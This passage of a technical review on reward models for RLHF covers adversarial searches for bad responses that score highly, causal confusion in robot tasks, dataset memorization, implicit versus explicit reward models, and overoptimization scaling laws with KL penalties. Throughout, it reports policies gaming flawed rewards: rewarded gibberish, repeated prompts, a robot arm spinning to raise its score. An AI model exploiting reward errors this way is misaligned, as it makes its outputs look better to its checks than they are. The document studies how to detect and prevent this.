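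Agreement was lower at the bottom of the human ranking than at the top, with a τ of 0.08 for the 100 lowest items and 0.19 for the 100 highest. Some items were ranked very differently. Volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th, while it came 6,591st in the reward models' average. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful content may have taught the models to give lower scores to any mention of certain groups.

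The volunteers were not a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question, so perfect agreement was unlikely. Chatbots also rarely answer in one word, and a strange score for a single token doesn't show how the reward model scores the same word in a full paragraph.

Scoring every possible answer also quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. On the original prompt, the smallest model's best single token scored 4.6, but the search found a three-token answer, the word "LIFE" after a pair of asterisks, that scored 9.4. Taken literally, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that more than 99% of raters would choose this answer over the best single token. Another search,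 on a prompt that allowed longer answers, found an ungrammatical string of warm words that scored even higher.

### Searching for bad responses with high scores

A response that a reward model scores highly may be good, so finding the model's errors also requires some sign that the response is bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model for this. They trained a language model to write responses that the reward model under test scores above average and the second scores very low.

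Four people then compared the results with other responses, without knowing which method had produced each one. An attempt succeeded if the reward model gave the higher score to the response that people considered worse. The researchers also tried two simpler methods. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other trained a policy on the reward model for three times the best number of steps.

| Reward model under test | Synonyms | Prolonged training | Deliberate search |
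|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

All three reward models were among the best on RewardBench, but they made obvious errors. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model rewarded text without punctuation.

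For the 70-billion-parameter model, people confirmed 83% of the errors, but a large language model acting as judge confirmed only 24%. A developer who used only that judge would have greatly underestimated the problem. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the bad responses may fool language-model judges too.

The search also shows more precisely when ensembles help. Bukharin and colleagues used a known reward model to define true quality, then measured how far two trained reward models disagreed about each response. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for the responses found by the search. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning only when it was large. However, because the search targets responses on which the two models disagree, it would miss any error that both make.

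The search also doesn't measure how common the errors are. Ordinary training doesn't look for responses that a second reward model scores poorly, and it may never reach the ones the search found. Even after prolonged training, the policy in the controlled setting often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. A successful search shows that a serious error exists and that a policy can produce it, but it doesn't show that the next policy will produce it.

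### When scores extrapolate correctly

Reward models can also be accurate on behavior far from their data. The best-known early example is T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learned a reward function from ranked recordings of mediocre performance in Atari games and simulated robotics. Agents trained on that reward often performed more than twice as well as the best recording, so the reward function must have been accurate enough to guide learning even on behavior better than any in its training data.

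Extrapolation works when the qualities that separate mediocre recordings from poor ones also separate excellent play from mediocre play. A similar trend fails for the 900-word answer, because extra length helps only up to a point. The comparisons don't show whether a trend will continue, so a developer can find out only by testing the reward model on behavior outside them.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger test with real robots. Its reward model, Robometer, starts from a pretrained model that processes video and text. It learns to estimate how far a robot has progressed through a task and to predict which of two videos shows the task done better. The training data contains more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. The researchers built the video pairs automatically, without human raters, by matching successes with failures,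 pairing videos of different tasks, and running parts of a video backward to imitate lost progress.

For the test, three institutions recorded 976 new videos in scenes that were not in the training data. They used six kinds of body, counting human hands, and three of the six were new to the model. The researchers compared versions of the model with different parts of the training left out:

| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | τ for ranking failed, partial and successful attempts |
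|---|---|---|
| Progress estimates only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| All the data, without the pretrained model | 0.51 | 0.01 |

A τ of 0.64 is well above the 0.50 of the best earlier system. The choice of test matters, because the first three versions look equally good on successful videos. The benefit of comparisons, which doubled τ, appears only when the versions rank good and bad attempts, and a policy in training will produce plenty of bad attempts. The comparisons alone probably did not produce this generalization, because without the pretrained model (last row) the ranking was no better than chance.

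The scores were also good enough to train policies. A robot arm that started with a 20% success rate on a task reached 85% after up to 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's scores, compared with 55% using the best earlier reward model. On a two-stage task, the arm reached 70% with Robometer and 20% with the earlier model. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so the exact values are uncertain, but the differences are large.

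Robometer's accuracy still varied with the data. On a separate collection of robot failures and corrections, its τ was 0.44, which rose to about 0.80 after the researchers fine-tuned it on recordings from that collection. Extrapolation alone was therefore much less accurate than training on the new data. The robot tasks also have fairly clear goals, such as putting a marker in a pen holder, while it's much less obvious what counts as progress toward a good essay.

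The policy experiments are stronger evidence because the reward model was fixed before the policies began to train on it. Researchers had usually judged a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it. In *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Lev McKinney and colleagues instead used the finished reward to train new agents from scratch, and found that it could fail even though the first agent had done well. How badly it failed depended on the design of the reward model and on which trajectories were in the data.

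A likely reason is that the first agent's behavior determined which comparisons the reward model was trained on. When the agent found a flaw, new comparisons could correct it, and the agent's behavior then changed. A new agent begins with different behavior and may do things that no comparison covers. A developer who plans to reuse a reward model should therefore test it by training at least one new policy.

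### What an average can hide

Two reward models can have the same average accuracy but fail on different kinds of pairs. When Hong and colleagues strengthened their penalty on an 8-billion-parameter model, its overall accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. But its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs, where the difference in quality is subtle, and fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy ones.

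Reward models with similar benchmark accuracy can give very different results once a policy is optimized against them. Bukharin and colleagues added about a thousand of the bad responses found by their search to a reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary response as the better one. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.0%, compared with 83.3% for standard training. But policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on the standard one.

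Random sampling alone can't rule out rare errors unless the sample is very large. If a test of n random cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so even a reward model with a perfect score could be wrong on one pair in a thousand. Errors that rare hardly change an average, but best-of-n with many draws can still select them often, as it does with the rare 900-word answer.

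The most direct test is to optimize a policy against the reward model and have people judge its responses at several points during optimization. Bukharin and colleagues describe the time until a policy starts exploiting the reward model's errors as the only known reliable measure of robustness. The test is expensive, and people can miss small declines in quality. The result applies only to the policy, prompts and amount of optimization tested, so a developer who changes any of these needs to repeat the test.

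## Finding out what sets the scores where there are no comparisons

Tests on behaviors outside the comparisons can show that a score is wrong, but the remedy depends on the cause. When the comparisons don't determine a score, the score that training produces depends on the features the network starts with, the pretrained model they come from, how the network computes a score, and the source of the labels.

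How strongly the network represents each feature can largely determine what sets the scores. Suppose the more correct of two answers is always also the longer one, and raters choose it 88% of the time, which implies a score gap of 2. The feature difference is (1, 3), with 1 for correctness and 3 for length, because the network represents length more strongly. Each training step changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 3, so weights that start at zero end at 0.2 and 0.6. Length then accounts for 1.8 of the 2 points. Training doesn't reach weights of 2 and 0, although they would fit the comparisons equally well.

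More comparisons of the same kind leave this split unchanged. A comparison between a short correct answer and a long incorrect one has the feature difference (1, −3), and the reward model gives the correct answer only a 17% chance of being chosen. If raters choose it 88% of the time, the only weights that fit both kinds of comparison are 2 for correctness and 0 for length.

### Features that went along with preference

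Causal confusion means learning a feature that accompanies the goal instead of the goal itself. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game. The coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. A computer-generated rater compared trajectories using a known true reward, which includes a penalty for the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Most trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to use the signed difference in position instead of the distance. A simplified version, with made-up positions, shows why the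 comparisons didn't expose the mistake:

| Spoon position | Score from distance | Score from signed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

The two scores rank the first three positions the same way, so only a comparison that includes a spoon behind the mouth can distinguish them. The learned reward encouraged the robot to move the spoon toward the person's head and even behind it.

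The reward model predicted 97.6% of held-out choices correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. Poor policy training can't explain the difference, because the reward model gave the worse policy an average score of 277 and the better one 124.

Tien and colleagues repeated the experiment with different amounts of data and on two other tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm has to touch a target, and in the other, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm.

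| Task | Comparisons | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 44% | 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4% | 83% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

More data helped a lot in the feeding task, perhaps because random actions sometimes took the spoon behind the mouth. It barely helped in the other two tasks. The larger datasets also contained less new behavior than their number of comparisons suggests. Tien and colleagues compared every pair in a set of trajectories, so 67 times as many comparisons came from only 8 times as many trajectories.

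One way to find which features set the score is to calculate how much it changes when each input changes slightly. In the feeding task, this gradient should change sign when the spoon passes the mouth, but it stayed nearly constant. In Reacher, the gradient showed a small reward for joint speed, which happened to go with slightly better performance in the training data. The policy increased its score by folding the arm and spinning it very fast.

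Removing joint angles and speeds from the reward model's inputs greatly improved performance in Reacher. That remedy doesn't work for feeding, because the reward model needs the spoon's position. In the scratching task, the inputs contained all the necessary information, but the network didn't learn to combine it. Adding an input that showed whether the robot had made a proper scratching motion sharply improved performance.

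Rater errors made the confusion worse. In one experiment, a simulated rater following the Bradley–Terry formula mislabeled just under 3% of pairs. The reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with an error-free rater, but the resulting policy was far worse. Collecting new comparisons that included the current policy's own behavior didn't solve the problem either, even after 50 rounds of data collection and retraining.

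### Memorized artifacts of the dataset

In a language-model dataset, the accompanying feature may be a trace of how researchers collected the data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such traces by measuring

memorization = P(rater's choice), pair in training data − P(rater's choice), pair left out,

where each term is an average over several reward models. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the reward model could mostly predict the choice from other pairs. If they are 0.90 and 0.30, the pair is an exception to what the model learned elsewhere, and the model had to memorize it.

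They trained the same 1-billion-parameter language model on 25 subsets of each of two datasets, leaving each user's pairs out of five of the subsets. They then trained a small network to predict memorization from differences between the responses, such as length and politeness, and from information about the users and conversations.

In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the responses, the strongest predictor was which model wrote each one. The reward models learned to give higher scores to responses from models that people usually preferred. When a rater chose a response from a less popular model, the reward models were moderately less accurate on pairs they had trained on and much less accurate on pairs they hadn't. This may explain part of the accuracy drop that Hong and colleagues found on responses from new language models.

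A single language model wrote all the responses in the second dataset, Community Alignment, so reward models trained on it couldn't use that shortcut. But they did much worse on left-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users' English proficiency and topics were similar to everyone else's, but nearly all had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorized something specific to this group.

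The reward models also gave higher scores to longer, more complex responses and to those that complied with the request. They could predict choices that fit these patterns even on new pairs, but had to memorize choices of short answers and refusals. Their scores on new pairs followed the general pattern, so a model can fit its training data well and still score longer responses higher.

These results are associations. Memorization is probably higher than usual because the researchers trained for three passes through the data, although validation accuracy peaked after one. In a smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the main predictors were the same.

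A random test split can't reveal these shortcuts, because the same language models and recruitment waves appear in both the training and test sets. Developers should instead hold out all responses from one language model, or all pairs from one group of users. Collecting more pairs from the same sources would reinforce the shortcuts. Pairs in which the same model wrote both responses don't differ in authorship, and pairs in which a usually weaker model gives the better answer contradict the authorship shortcut.

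### Pairs that separate the features

A simple first check is to plot the reward score against a feature suspected of influencing it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) does this for length in mathematical reasoning. It groups answers by length and measures how much the normalized reward varies between groups. The variance was 0.03 for its own method, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods designed to reduce length bias. A flat curve isn't always right, because longer answers can be better.

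Editing one response gives stronger evidence. For example, a developer can pad an answer without changing its content and compare the two scores. If the padded version scores higher and people don't prefer it, the reward model gives too much weight to length. The pair is also useful training data once a person has judged it.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) fine-tuned reward models on edited pairs that taught them to penalize five features: length, jargon, vagueness, heavy structure and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Miscalibration relative to human judgments fell by 22.8% for vagueness, 17.1% for jargon and 3.4% for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had favored structure about as much as people did and sycophancy less than people did, so training against these two features moved the models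 further from human preferences. Developers should measure how much people value a feature before adding pairs that penalize it.

Edits can also introduce confounds. If an editor corrects an answer and also makes it longer, comparing the two versions still doesn't separate correctness from length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this by taking two answers to one question, attaching them to an unrelated question, and labeling the pair a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so differences between them, such as bullet points, shouldn't affect their scores. These pairs need no further human judgments, but they teach the reward model to ignore bullet points only in irrelevant answers, so it could still overvalue them in relevant ones.

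### Scores implied by a policy

Two reward models can start from the same language model, train on the same pairs with the same loss, and still generalize differently because they compute scores differently. An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's final internal state. The implicit reward model in direct preference optimization uses the trained policy's probabilities instead:

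implicit score = β × log(policy's probability of the response / reference policy's probability).

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on three preference datasets, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the two kinds performed about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by as much as 7%.

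Lin and colleagues also tested changes in prompts and responses separately. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback and generated new responses. The implicit model did worse than the explicit one in both tests. This difference also affected the trained policies. After two rounds in which a reward model labeled new responses for further training, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with the explicit model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

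One proposed explanation was that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), using a task where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The model had to recognize routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model recognized correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it never generated a correct route itself.

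Their own explanation is that implicit models depend more on the exact words. They first consider an explicit model whose internal states h stay fixed during training. After one training step on a pair, the score of any other response changes by

learning rate × P(opposite choice) × h(other response) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)].

The dot product is positive if the other response's internal state aligns more closely with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. A paraphrase of the chosen response can therefore gain score even if the two share no words.

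An implicit model uses a separate set of output weights for each token. Suppose the training responses are single tokens and raters prefer "Yes" to "No". Training changes only those two tokens' output weights, because the terms involving the rest of the vocabulary cancel in the score difference. The scores of "Sure" and "Nope" therefore start equal and stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model's accuracy on tokens absent from the training data stays at exactly 50%, however long it trains. In terms of coverage, a comparison between "Sure" and "Nope" has infinite width for the implicit model. The explicit model can still rank them correctly if its internal states place "Sure" near "Yes".

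With longer responses, the implicit model can do worse than chance. Raising the probability of one phrase can lower the probability of alternatives that would fit in the same place, including phrases with the same meaning. Lowering the probability of a rejected phrase can raise the probability of its alternatives. Razin and colleagues demonstrated this by training explicit and implicit models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both were perfectly accurate on the original phrases. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time.

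The difference was smaller, and sometimes reversed, in more realistic tests with six language models:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
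| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models' 10-point lead on mathematics and code is unexplained, but because of it, developers can't assume an explicit model will be better on every kind of unfamiliar data. The tests by Lin and colleagues used chat and summarization data, where the subject and wording may have changed less than they do between chat and mathematics.

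Rewritten pairs like those in *reWordBench* can reveal this problem. More comparisons with the same wording won't help much, but comparisons that express the same content in different words should. Training an explicit model on the existing comparisons may be simpler, since it requires no new labels.

### Values inherited from pretraining

How an explicit reward model generalizes depends on its internal states, and therefore on the language model that supplies them. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by extending the earlier one-word test of ten reward models to 54 prompts. Models built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "family". Two models from the same developer, trained on the same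 preference data, also differed in this way. On the prompt about the greatest thing ever, the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest.

The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. To compare two language models across their shared vocabulary, Christian and colleagues calculated for each token

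½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The second factor is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under KL-penalized training, up to a constant and a scale. The first keeps tokens that neither model would ever use from dominating the ranking. For the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" came first among 85,517 tokens. "Love" was second from last, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

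Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With a second dataset of up to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to close most of it. But even after 100,000 comparisons, reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma.

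The reward model is supposed to represent the raters' preferences, but the choice of language model partly determines whether it favors "Freedom" or "Love". This is a concern even though neither answer is wrong. As with the earlier one-word test, the results may not carry over to full responses.

Developers can test for inherited biases by training a second reward model on the same comparisons, starting with a language model from a different family. Large differences between the two models' scores show where the comparisons haven't overcome the biases of the original language models. These experiments show that general preference data can reduce the bias, but slowly. Comparisons in which people choose between the two values should reduce it with fewer labels, although Christian and colleagues didn't test this.

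### Labels from a weaker model

When people can't judge a task reliably, developers may have to train a strong model on labels from a less capable source. Researchers study this through weak-to-strong training, in which a small language model is the teacher and a larger one is the student. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used teachers with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and students with 8 billion. They trained each teacher on half of a preference dataset, had it label the other half, and trained the student on those labels. They then tested both models on the original dataset and on others that were also about helpfulness or harmlessness.

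A student could outperform its teacher on the original dataset but not on another. After training on Anthropic's harmlessness data, a Llama student was 3.1 points more accurate than its teacher on held-out pairs from that dataset, but no better on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels replaces broadly useful pretrained features with ones specific to the dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original strong model and adds a penalty to the training loss:

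loss = preference loss + λ × mean squared difference between the student's and the copy's internal states.

The penalty covers only the tokens of the two responses. They compared this with other ways of limiting change, using Llama models trained on a dataset called HelpSteer3. The figures are the student's lead over its teacher, in percentage points:

| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
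|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Stopping early | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalizing changes to the weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| ANCHOR | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

ANCHOR increased training time by about 14% in one typical run. It didn't work everywhere. With Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, the student trained with ANCHOR was 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, while the student trained the ordinary way was 0.04 points less accurate. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to didn't fix this.

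Weak labels also explained only a small part of the problem. On unfamiliar datasets, ordinary students scored an average of 6.4 points below the ceiling for strong models trained on correct labels. Le and colleagues attribute 1.2 of those points to the weak labels. The other 5.2 would remain even if the students had trained on the original dataset's correct labels. ANCHOR removed most of the 1.2-point loss but left the 5.2-point loss in place.

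Developers can make the same distinction by training one student on the teacher's labels and another on trusted labels for the same pairs. If both fail on a new dataset, better labels for the old pairs won't solve the problem, and developers need comparisons from the new domain. If only the student trained on the teacher's labels fails, those labels are at fault. More labels from that teacher would repeat its systematic errors, so the trusted labels should go to pairs where the teacher is likely to be wrong.

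Preserving pretrained features may also preserve pretrained values. Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models with a penalty that protected the language model's ability to generate text, and found a large gap between them even after more than 630,000 comparisons. They didn't isolate the effect of that penalty, and Le and colleagues didn't measure values. A developer who uses ANCHOR can check by training anchored reward models from two language models and comparing their scores on questions where values conflict.

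## Optimizing a policy without leaving the covered region

Even when developers know why a reward model fails outside the covered region, they have to restrain the optimization to keep the policy from moving there. They can limit how far the policy moves from a reference policy, or lower the scores of behavior whose reward the comparisons leave uncertain.

### How quality rises and then falls

By 2022, researchers had often seen overoptimization but had rarely measured it carefully, because tracking true quality through a training run takes many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs,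 optimized a policy against each one, and scored the results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Two curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, d follows from the number of draws, since the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve gives:

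| Responses drawn | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = a/(2b), which here is reached at 147 draws. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data on up to 1,000 draws and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. The small reward model's score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so it did not show the decline.

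Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. Random error in the scores can't explain the decline. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed and the noise has half the variance of the true score. Selecting for a high learned score then selects partly for noise, so only two-thirds of the apparent gain is real, but true quality still rises with the learned score however hard one optimizes. If Gao and colleagues are right, noise lowers a, while poor extrapolation raises b. They didn't test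 this explanation directly. The gold model also came from the same family as the smaller reward models, so the experiment may understate errors that all of them share.

The curves have held up well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a law that includes the amount of preference data. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

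### What a KL penalty guarantees

A KL penalty keeps the policy on the rising part of the curve by penalizing distance from the initial policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so training with a penalty gave the same result as training without one and stopping early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

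Limiting the distance does allow a proof that the policy will be good. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, start from a simple bound. Suppose every learned score lies between −R and R. The reference policy pays no penalty, and the optimized policy must do at least as well after paying its own. Its average score can be at most 2R higher, so

β × KL(policy, reference policy) ≤ 2R.

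With R = 3 and β = 2, the KL divergence can't exceed 3.

The analysis assumes that the compared responses come from the reference policy. The risk then depends on the density ratio, which is a response's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. If the ratio never exceeds C, the loss is at most a constant times C × √(mean squared error of the scores on the reference policy's responses). Because the KL divergence is limited, C has to bound the ratio only for policies within that limit. Song and colleagues call this condition local coverage. It is weaker than global coverage, which requires the same bound for every possible policy.

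Direct preference optimization needs global coverage, as a counterexample with three responses shows. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the reference policy produces each half the time and never produces C. Direct preference optimization scores a response by β times the logarithm of its density ratio. With β = 1, a policy that gives A and B each a score of −0.1 correctly rates them as equal. But it produces each of them only 45.2% of the time, which leaves 9.5% for C. Nothing in the loss prevents this, because the training data never includes C. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, since the reference policy never produces C.

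Reinforcement learning avoids this failure because it samples from the current policy, so the policy would incur the penalty as soon as it wrote C. The proof also requires bounded scores, since an infinite score for C would outweigh any penalty. Developers commonly bound scores by clipping or normalizing them.

Song and colleagues use the same idea to fix direct preference optimization. Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty computed on fresh responses from the policy, which need no labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. HyPO still performed worse than full reinforcement learning, so the theory may not explain everything that makes online training better.

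### Where a KL penalty falls short

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the density ratio is enormous for some responses. Suppose a policy gives one response a tenth of the time, and that response is e²⁵, or 72 billion, times as likely as under the reference policy. If all other responses keep their relative frequencies, the KL divergence is only 2.4. Best-of-n with 29 draws has the same KL divergence, but it can never make any response more than 29 times as likely. Policies with the same KL divergence can therefore carry very different risks. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same quality.

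Ratios of this size occur in practice. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite 2022 measurements in which the average ratio exceeded e²⁵ during training. They also measured a KL divergence of 456 between two released chat models, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B, whose responses a developer might well combine in one project. They conclude that the coverage the theory requires probably doesn't hold for language models.

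Long responses easily reach such ratios. If each of 500 tokens becomes about 5% more likely, the whole response becomes e²⁵ times as likely. The response's features can stay inside the covered region when each token's probability changes this little. Ratios this large make the guarantee too weak to be useful, but the scores may still be accurate.

The penalty also measures distance from a policy, not from the covered region. In the four-answer example, nearly all the comparisons were between two jargon-filled answers, so a reference policy that wrote answers as often as they appear in the data would use jargon 99.5% of the time. With β = 1, the penalized policy would still use jargon about 99% of the time, even if the reward model scored every answer correctly. The penalty keeps the policy close to answers that appear often, even though their value relative to a plain answer depends on a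 single judgment.

The mismatch can be worse when the comparisons come from other language models. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) considers a starting policy that is equally likely to make any of three choices. The data covers a good choice thoroughly but a poor one with only a single comparison. If their true scores differ by 1, the poor choice has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it wins, training raises its probability. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that direct preference optimization and several variants can lose more than 0.15 points, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least about 10%, even though the best policy is close to the starting one.

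Extreme scores cause a separate problem, which depends on how quickly errors become rare as they get larger (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*). Suppose one response in a trillion has a score that is a million points too high. A policy that produces such responses 0.1% of the time gains 1,000 points on average, at a KL divergence of only 0.02. The other 99.9% of its output is unchanged, so true quality hardly improves. If the chance of an error instead fell exponentially with its size, the one-in-a-trillion error might be about 28 points, and the same shift would gain only 0.03.

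Errors of the first kind are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that under such errors, some policies get arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty, yet are no better than the starting model. When errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, and clipping scores removes extreme values anyway. But a systematic error can still do harm when the tail is light. The 900-word answer led by only 6 points, which was enough to give it most of the policy's probability once β was small.

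### Choosing by a lower bound

Pessimism ties the restraint to the comparisons themselves. Zhu and colleagues calculate a range of plausible scores for each answer and choose the answer whose range has the highest lower end:

lower bound = learned score − c × width.

The score and the width are both measured relative to a reference answer. The bound scale c is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

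In the four-answer example, the trouble came when the rater happened to prefer a2 to a3 in their only comparison. The reward model then learned that jargon was good. Take a3 as the reference and suppose c is 0.3, about one and a half standard errors. (The theorem leaves the exact value open.)

| Answer | Learned score | Width relative to a3 | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: jargon, with an example | 1.46 | 10.10 | −1.57 | −0.9 |
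| a2: jargon, no example | 1.36 | 10.05 | −1.65 | −1 |
| a3: plain, no example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a4: plain, with an example | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.1 |

A greedy policy picks a1 and loses 1 point compared with a4, the best answer. The pessimistic policy picks a3 and loses only 0.1. This protection has a small downside when the rater answers correctly, because a greedy policy then usually finds a4, while the pessimistic one still picks a3.

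Ten times as many comparisons of a1 with a2 would lower c to 0.095. If the learned value of a worked example stayed at 0.1, the lower bound for a4 would rise just above zero and the policy would switch to it. The penalty on a1 would stay at about 3 points, because the width of a comparison between a1 and a3 grows as fast as c shrinks. More data on the worked example helps the policy use worked examples without reducing the uncertainty about jargon.

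The guarantee follows in three steps, provided the true scores lie within their ranges. The chosen answer is at least as good as its lower bound. That lower bound is at least as high as the best answer's, or the policy would have chosen the best answer. And the best answer's lower bound is below its true score by at most 2c times its width. So

loss ≤ 2c × width of the best answer.

The comparisons only have to cover the best answer well. They can leave the rewards of bad answers undetermined, since the penalty keeps the policy away from those answers. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

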